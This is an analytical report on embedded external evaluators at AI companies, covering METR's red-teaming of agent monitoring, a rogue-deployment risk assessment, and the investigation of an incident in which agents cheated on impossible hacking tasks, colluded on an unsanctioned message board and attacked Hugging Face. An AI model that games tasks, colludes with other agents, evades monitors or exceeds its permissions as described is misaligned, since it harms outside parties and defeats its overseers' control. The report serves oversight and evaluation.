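|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agent monitoring (March) | 1 | 3 weeks | Covered only part of the system |
| Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (May) | A METR team | 1 month | Companies controlled which of their non-public facts METR could print |
| Hugging Face incident, at OpenAI (August) | 3 | 6 days on site | No use of the main model and no direct view of infrastructure data |
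| OpenAI's agent monitoring (October) | 2 | 3 weeks | Left out changes that OpenAI was already making |
| Acceleration of AI research at Anthropic (November) | About 2.5 full-time | 11 weeks | Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence |

Without the Frontier Risk Report, this comes to about 40 person-weeks, which is less than one full-time employee works in a year.

### Anthropic's agent monitoring

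A member of Anthropic's staff proposed the March assessment, and David Rein carried it out for METR. METR (2026) reported that Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to internal systems and information and made staff available for questions throughout.

Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring and security systems. By the time METR published its account in late March, Anthropic had patched some of them, including the subagent bug, which it fixed within a day. METR judged that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, its leading model at the time.

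That judgment is narrow because METR was comparing the weaknesses with what Anthropic had claimed, and a modest claim can still hold when testing finds substantial weaknesses. Rein had also tested only some of the systems, so the exercise gave no estimate of how many weaknesses remained in the others.

Rein also produced recordings of agents carrying out covert attacks, and a small set of test problems about planning such attacks. Anthropic's engineers could replay the recordings after each change to the monitoring software to check whether it still raised an alarm. The recordings may be more useful than the individual patches, since Anthropic changes its software all the time.

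### The Frontier Risk Report

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR asked whether the agents that AI companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The four participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast their models were improving.

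METR asked what harmful actions the agents could take (means), whether they might attempt them (motive), and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them (opportunity). It concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. METR expected that robustness to rise substantially within months, so the finding about limited robustness is probably out of date by now.

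METR could publish this conclusion without the companies' approval, but the companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies removed a number of other supporting details without a note in the text. Each company could also have left the project without public notice, though all four stayed.

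METR acknowledged that it was also constrained by its wish to stay on good terms with the companies. A reader commented beneath METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and in some cases dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Each choice can be justified in a pilot, but together they make it hard to tell which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards, which a regulator or an investor would want to know.

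The report was a risk estimate for a single month. METR's summary doesn't list any safeguards that the companies changed in response.

### The Hugging Face incident

The evaluators who went to OpenAI in July were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, how the agents reasoned, and whether the agents tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

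METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, and the exercises' designers estimate that 30% to 40% are impossible to solve as intended. The attack grew out of efforts by agents with impossible tasks to find ways to cheat.

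The raw reasoning was probably the most valuable thing OpenAI shared. It showed that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, and were less interested in stealing answers. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Hugging Face's server logs could show a break-in, but they could hardly have revealed any of this.

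More data also helped the evaluators correct mistakes. For the first two visits, OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, it added an overlapping set of 1,196, found with a simpler, broader search. Until then, the evaluators had believed that a recurring term on the message board referred to a phase of a large joint project. From the new transcripts, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the cheating.

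To test whether the larger set was complete, the evaluators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good way to check a sample that a developer has chosen, because it tests one source against another. It works less well for what the agents did outside the board. OpenAI also did not copy the board until 20 July, when agents already had enough control of the system to alter it. The evaluators thought alteration unlikely but could not rule it out.

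#### What the investigators could not do

The investigators could not query the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, so they could not test whether it would attack again in a similar situation or do something worse. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. A rule giving outsiders the same access as employees would therefore not have helped. An investigation agreement would need to require the developer to keep the model available for supervised tests.

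The evaluators also had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They could ask for more datasets, and OpenAI provided several, but they had to know or guess that a dataset existed before they could ask for it. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the data.

The AI agents that did most of the reading for the evaluators ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data behind an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, one described a plainly malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either.

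Sol was also an awkward choice of assistant because it had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have caught one. It would have been useful to have another company's model reread a sample of the transcripts, though OpenAI might well have refused to send its secrets to a competitor.

OpenAI supplied METR with about $400,000 in usage credits, or roughly $67,000 for each day on site. METR took no payment, and its policy allows free credits. After its recent fundraising, METR could have afforded the usage itself, but it could not have bought the speed it needed. Between the first visit and the third, OpenAI raised the limit on the evaluators' use of the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute. If OpenAI had left the limit unchanged, the evaluators would have had to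 analyse much less of the data, even if no one had refused them access.

#### What was out of scope

The evaluators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went, or whether the planned repairs were adequate. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI's own 37-page report, published the same day, covers much more. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes it as a full account that runs from before the attack through the days after it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report disclosed that agents eventually gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

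METR and Redwood Research did not see OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* before publication and did not check its claims. The report names the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike among the advisers OpenAI engaged to validate key findings. So the public has an independent account of what the agents did and thought over about a week, but it has to rely on OpenAI and advisers OpenAI engaged to learn why the safeguards failed and whether they have been fixed.

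OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version of the report had more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the evaluators paraphrased some of the others. METR said that, apart from the redactions marked in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

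A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter preferred the model of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American air crashes. OpenAI did agree to the extra visits, and METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. But METR also disclosed that worry about discouraging other companies from admitting investigators had affected its judgment calls during drafting. The NTSB doesn't have that worry because airlines cannot refuse its investigations.

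### OpenAI's agent monitoring

While the Hugging Face investigation was under way, two other evaluators, Rein and Adam Kaufman, were testing OpenAI's agent monitoring. Rein had done the March exercise at Anthropic, and Kaufman works for Redwood Research. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their three weeks of work, from 21 July to 11 August. They could read OpenAI's internal codebase and documentation, and the configuration of the monitoring system, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

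METR found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system that could, in principle, have let agents escape monitoring or exceed their permissions. It also estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring for models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

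Nobody without inside access could have produced that estimate, but it is imprecise. The share of traffic outside monitoring could be 6% or 25%, even though the evaluators could read the code. The monitor might also fail to recognise misbehaviour in traffic that is eligible for monitoring.

The estimate doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's own figure of less than 0.1% missed, because the two may cover different traffic at different dates. But outsiders can't easily reconcile them, because only OpenAI received the evaluators' 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. Reuters reported that the agreement barred METR and Redwood from independently disclosing what OpenAI had redacted, although some earlier evaluations had allowed this. Both groups said they expected more transparency in future.

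OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. They also did not evaluate the changes OpenAI was making to the monitoring system during their visit, so when the summary appeared in October, it described a system OpenAI had already altered.

The two projects at OpenAI also left a gap, because neither team had the job of determining whether OpenAI's monitoring should have caught the attack on Hugging Face. An outsider would arguably ask that question first, and METR had staff in the building who could have worked on it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt knew in detail what the agents had done but had agreed not to assess the safeguards. Rein and Kaufman knew the monitoring system, but their task was to estimate its coverage in general and find out whether agents could subvert it.

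### The pace of AI research at Anthropic

METR's longest assessment examined the speed of AI progress. If AI systems greatly speed up the research that produces their successors, dangerous abilities could appear before companies or governments are ready for them. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on training, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The work occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR again took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

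Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Their estimate is based mainly on an index that Anthropic uses to combine benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

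The number depends a good deal on the method. METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

Internal data let METR confidently rule out faster growth in training compute, an obvious explanation for the speed-up. An outsider who had to guess the compute behind each model could hardly have done so. METR's estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI is much weaker, and METR describes it as substantially uncertain.

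Some of the evidence from inside the companies was poor. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them, and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR also found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It was not confident in that finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail, and an evaluator given less detail might have published one of those earlier views.

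#### Two versions of the same risk report

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

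The public sentence left out how close the estimate was, though it was not false. The omission matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing catastrophic risk, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Only someone with access to both versions could have found the difference, but comparing them took no technical skill.

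#### The redactions

Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, among other things. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and so worsen the risk that METR is worried about. This is a reasonable argument for withholding a description of a training method, but a less convincing one for withholding evidence of how large the speed-up is. The two may be hard to separate. A second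 evaluator, under the same confidentiality terms, could review the redacted evidence and say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusions, which would give readers a check without revealing the method to competitors.

McCandlish announced no change to Anthropic's research in response. The company promised its own analysis of the pace of progress within weeks, and new safety and security measures. McCandlish also pointed out that the assessment began well before Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators and is separate from it, so it shouldn't count as that programme's first result.

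### How much did deeper access add?

The evaluators learned things they could not have learned from outside. It is harder to say how much better their conclusions were, because nobody has given the same question to a second team with less access. The closest comparison comes from METR's work on automated research at Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the relevant section of the company's February risk report and could show that the argument was weak. For instance, the staff survey behind it had too few respondents and overly coarse questions. By November, METR could give its own estimate of the acceleration in research. But Anthropic had newer models by then, and METR had a different question and far more time, so access explains only part of the improvement.

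The comparison is slightly cleaner for the acceleration figure, which Anthropic had estimated at 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR got 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. The difference is small relative to a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and Anthropic's own figure already reflected inside knowledge.

The evaluators' opinion changed more. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes this with some surprise, since people inside the companies had been saying much the same thing in public for months. On this view, METR needed access mainly to believe what insiders had already said. That would still be very useful, because Anthropic's staff have commercial reasons to describe their models as powerful, and a reader who discounts their statements for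 that reason can give more weight to METR's.

All five assessments also took place at companies that had agreed to them, so they are a poor guide to what evaluators would find at a company that had not agreed. METR led or took part in every one, and Rein did both tests of agent monitoring, alone or with one colleague. The results may therefore depend as much on having a few unusually skilled people as on the access they had. The Frontier Risk Report is the only one of the five that provides evidence about Google and Meta.

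A proper comparison would take few resources. Before an embedded team starts work, a developer could give a second team the documents and model access that outside evaluators usually get, and ask both teams the same question. The second team would record its answer and its confidence before seeing the first team's findings. If the answers matched on most questions, developers could reserve embedded access for the questions on which the answers differed. Even one such trial, on a question as simple as what share of agent traffic a company monitors, would provide more evidence about the value of access than another assessment like the current ones.

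## What terms have Anthropic and OpenAI given embedded evaluators?

Anthropic has given METR terms fairly close to the employee-like access that it and OpenAI both promised in September 2026. OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators are narrower, and two of those evaluators have said publicly that their agreements fall short.

### The September pledges

In the essay, Amodei asked every frontier company to give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and committed Anthropic to going first. He worded the promise differently in a post on X that day, which The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) quoted, offering "permanent, employee-level access to our systems." He wrote there that evaluators would verify that Anthropic keeps to its safety measures, report on incidents, and assess models' alignment during training. Anthropic planned to give them desks, access badges and company laptops,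 according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Amodei also said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control."

The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported that Altman quickly promised to adopt Amodei's suggestion of "independent evaluators with employee-like access". Days later OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence" and that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before any testing starts. Requiring this agreement in advance is in some tension with Altman's promise, since employees don't negotiate a scope before they open a colleague's document.

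Neither chief executive said which employee's access the evaluators' access would match. A recruiter and a senior alignment researcher at OpenAI can presumably open very different files. Charnock and colleagues later used the access of staff who do similar risk work, which is one reasonable standard.

### The October dispute over publication

In mid-October, Reuters reported in a story carried by The Indian Express that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

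One measure under discussion to protect trade secrets was to have employees watch the embedded teams. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would have done little harm if it applied only to individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR would have had to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the public would have lost an evaluator able to compare the two from inside.

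Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said it lets evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. With firms that are new to it, Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

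These replies don't contradict much of the story. Anthropic confirmed that it wants approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI's denial covers the whole text of a report but not parts of it. How much OpenAI can remove depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw one existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. If a contract treats all of it as confidential, the company can remove the evidence from a report and leave only the conclusions.

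### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, a few days after the Reuters story. The terms set out three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators at the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact their reports, but they may challenge the redactions in public. Evaluators at the top tier have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access.

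METR has the most access of these evaluators. CNA reported that its six staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This is very close to the standard that Charnock and colleagues set. Anthropic is also encouraging employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News. In the invented case, the engineer who noticed that agent monitoring was off could mention it to a METR evaluator over lunch.

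Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions within narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

It isn't clear how narrow those categories are. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture as examples. Anthropic already keeps essentially all of these from METR, so if the list were complete, it would have little to redact beyond secrets that METR came across by accident. But in METR's separate study of research speed, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which doesn't obviously belong in any of the three categories. METR's first report as an embedded evaluator should show whether Anthropic can still make such redactions.

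The other evaluators have much more limited terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. A trial period makes sense because Anthropic has to learn whether an outsider can keep secrets. But it also lets Anthropic decide whether SecureBio moves to a higher tier while SecureBio is judging Anthropic's work and Anthropic can still block the review.

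Amodei's promise that evaluators can publish without editorial control applies, subject to redactions, to the upper two tiers but not the lowest. Anthropic has not said publicly which tier Faculty belongs to. The tier matters because Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In September, Anthropic said it was still working out what Faculty could access and how it would report. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

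### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's contracts were still unsigned around the start of October, when it fired three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them have linked their dismissal to contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak, the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation, wrote on X that OpenAI gave the reason for the firing only verbally, as "the way I communicated with METR," and did not say which communication it meant. Korbak added that talking to METR was part of the job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quoted the post at length. Korbak had warned colleagues for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and believes those warnings were the real cause.

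In a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni described a similar exit call and recalled hearing that OpenAI had lost trust because of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Balesni took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied it. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, reported in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang did not describe a similar conversation in the posts newspapers quoted, but warned that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

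OpenAI rejects this account. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October statement in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had disclosed in their letter. They also said that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for doing so. They added that many OpenAI researchers work productively with outside safety organisations, and promised to remain extremely forgiving of mistakes made in good faith.

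Both sides could be describing the same acts. If an employee gave METR a document that OpenAI considered off limits, OpenAI could call that mishandling even if the employee considered it part of the job. Outsiders can't tell whether this is what happened, because OpenAI has not said what information it meant or who received it. Companies often keep such details private, and they can have good reasons to.

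OpenAI's remaining staff know that it fired a colleague who worked with METR, but not exactly what they may share with evaluators. A cautious engineer will probably tell an evaluator less than the rules allow, largely regardless of who is right. Written guidance on what staff may share, agreed with the evaluators and available to every employee, would help more than another assurance that OpenAI welcomes debate.

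### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. It offered assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", chosen to suit each evaluation. Each assessor negotiated separately, and the terms differ a good deal.

#### Transluce

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of any of the four agreements. Transluce is to spend six weeks on site from early December, examining how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking. It gets a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, along with their raw reasoning. It can also read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

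OpenAI approves each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment. It can request more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which should discourage arbitrary refusals.

The publication terms are weaker. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover almost anything Transluce learns on site. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, although these models are a large part of the reason for putting evaluators inside the company. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its users and that OpenAI's tests had missed this, it would have to leave the finding out of its public report.

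The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board is to receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. This is close to the escalation process that Charnock and colleagues recommend, but it lacks their final step of going to a government body.

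#### Apollo Research

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's work on the four claims about subversion as a pilot "with scoped rules of access". UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo receives relevant code and datasets, along with records of reinforcement learning that include the available reasoning and rewards, and can query intermediate checkpoints. This access is limited to the agreed claims, particular models and set periods.

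OpenAI may withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, that would create a security risk or that it needs to protect as intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information because it might make the company look bad. But a damaging training record may well contain intellectual property too, and the published terms don't name anyone outside OpenAI who could decide the real reason for withholding it.

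OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio reported that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who isn't on the list therefore couldn't discuss a worry about management with Apollo in any depth without the company knowing first.

Apollo can publish even an approved employee's statements only with OpenAI's attestation or independent proof. Suppose an approved engineer says that the team removed some training tasks after a model began to game them. Apollo is to have records of OpenAI's interventions in training, so it could look for the change there and, if it found the change, publish it without asking anyone. But if the engineer is talking about a model outside the agreed scope, Apollo has no records to check and must ask OpenAI for a formal statement.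 By asking, Apollo would reveal what someone had said, and with a short list of approved staff, OpenAI might easily guess who said it.

A milder rule would let Apollo publish such a remark labelled as one employee's unconfirmed account, so that readers could give it less weight. METR did much the same when it published an Anthropic employee's remarks about defences against reward hacking.

#### METR and Goodfire

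METR may search one training run at OpenAI, where it can sample checkpoints, records of training and testing, and the results of monitoring for misalignment. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of its agent monitoring, which is meant to be broader than this summer's test. METR and OpenAI have not yet agreed on the scope of that assessment, according to the announcement that thezvi quotes.

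In October, METR had written that outside investigators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, contrasts this with OpenAI's announcement, which refers to "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" without defining them.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, which seems fair. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, and Goodfire plans to publish some of its findings, but the public won't learn much from it about whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

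### The terms side by side

"Undisclosed" in the table means that the parties' quoted statements and the press accounts give no details.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use, minus customer data, privileged material and model architecture | Code, data, training records and checkpoints, for agreed claims, models and periods | Checkpoints and records from one large training run | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | Model internals and training runs; limits undisclosed |
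| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share as they would with colleagues | Approved staff; others only once OpenAI knows | Undisclosed | Approved researchers | Undisclosed |
| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports; staff remarks need attestation or independent proof | Allowed after OpenAI's redactions | One report, with nothing on internal-only models | Some findings, as the work proceeds |
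| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR may dispute them publicly | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Funding | Undisclosed | OpenAI supplies tools and computing; any fee undisclosed | Undisclosed | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Undisclosed |
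| Duration | "Permanent" in Amodei's pledge; contract term undisclosed | Four months | Undisclosed | Six weeks | Undisclosed |
| Termination | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The termination row matters most for METR at Anthropic. OpenAI has little need to dismiss Transluce during a six-week pilot, since it can decline to arrange another. But Amodei called METR's access to Anthropic permanent, and the public doesn't know whether Anthropic could end it at any time, whether it would owe METR notice or reasons, or what METR could say afterwards.

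The funding row is less worrying for METR than for the others because METR took no payment for its earlier work at either company. A fee would be normal for Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, but readers should still know whether there is one.

### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Some critics of the November agreements wanted them to succeed. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." In a post that thezvi quotes, Balesni recalled watching outside auditors haggle with OpenAI over small improvements in access during Balesni's last week at the company. Balesni asked colleagues why the talks were necessary when Altman had already promised so much, and nobody had a good answer.

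OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That claim has some merit, since training records with rewards and reasoning, unreleased models and intermediate checkpoints go well beyond what a pre-release test usually offers. Altman set no date in September, and few companies would open everything to four outside groups at once.

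The lack of standards explains some of the restrictions better than others. Without a standard, it is hard to say how many checkpoints an assessor needs or how OpenAI should supervise an experiment on an unreleased model. But OpenAI didn't need a standard to let an assessor talk to willing employees or read the staff chat. Anthropic had no more standards to follow than OpenAI did, yet about a month after the pledges it gave METR access comparable to that of its own risk staff.

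The comparison makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should, because the company has given employee-like access to only one evaluator and keeps a veto over others. Still, the comparison shows that such access was possible this autumn.

The assessors' own accounts of their limits are stronger evidence than the critics' accounts, because an assessor needs its host's help and so has reason to speak well of it. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. In September, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that meaningful outside testing needs evaluators with "employee-equivalent access", but it then accepted much less. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that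 OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive result.

If Meinke is right, the access has narrowed since the announcement. EconoTimes published no reply from OpenAI, which may see the narrower access as the normal first stage of a two-stage project. Apollo's reports should clarify this, because OpenAI agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

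OpenAI has not given anyone employee-like access in the ordinary sense of the term. It is unclear whether it still intends to, and its next agreements will be better evidence of that than its statements. OpenAI and Transluce plan to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models, deeper access to the alignment tests and information on how the results affect decisions to release a model. That would be real progress, but it would still fall short of the access OpenAI pledged if assessors could speak only to people the company had approved.

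### Google, Meta and xAI

Leaders of other developers welcomed Amodei's essay in more guarded terms. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed working through. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Neither remark commits a company to admitting embedded evaluators.

Google and Meta have some experience with outside evaluators. Both took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which shows that they will share sensitive systems, at least for a short exercise on agreed terms. Like xAI, they have promised under the White House accord to hire an outside auditor or evaluator, but they could meet that promise by hiring someone who reads documents and never works inside the company.

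## How have inspections and monitorships in other fields ended?

Embedded evaluation of AI developers is too new to show how such arrangements end, but weapons inspectors, company monitors and police monitors have left many places over several decades, and failed to leave some others. When they left, it was seldom because they had certified that the job was done.

### Iraq's disarmament

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire with Iraq. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and any material it could use in a nuclear weapon. A new special commission, UNSCOM, would inspect the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would inspect the nuclear programme. The inspectors could visit the sites Iraq declared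 and any others that UNSCOM chose.

The UN Security Council expected the inspectors to finish quickly in Iraq, but their mandate lasted sixteen years. Iraq had 15 days to declare its weapons, and the Secretary-General had 45 days to draw up a plan for Iraq to surrender them within another 45.

Paragraph 22 of the resolution set the main test for ending sanctions. Other countries could again buy Iraqi goods, chiefly oil, once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed all the required actions on weapons. The ban on selling to Iraq had a looser test, a regular review of the government's "policies and practices". Long-term monitoring, meant to stop Iraq from rearming, had no end date.

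Tying sanctions to disarmament gave Iraq a strong reason to want the inspectors to finish. But the inspectors could only report to the UN Security Council, and the sanctions stayed in force until the Council agreed to lift them, so any permanent member could prolong them with a veto.

In March 1997, Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, weakened Iraq's incentive to comply on weapons by rejecting the view that sanctions should end if it did. In her *Policy Speech on Iraq* (1997), she said that Iraq had to comply with all the Council's resolutions. Iraq protested in its *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* that this contradicted paragraph 22. Iraq was right about oil exports, though her position largely fitted the looser test for sales to Iraq. According to *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020), Albright's position left Iraq's leaders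 in a bind. The Council was unlikely to lift sanctions if they revealed more about their weapons, and would not lift them if they kept denying everything.

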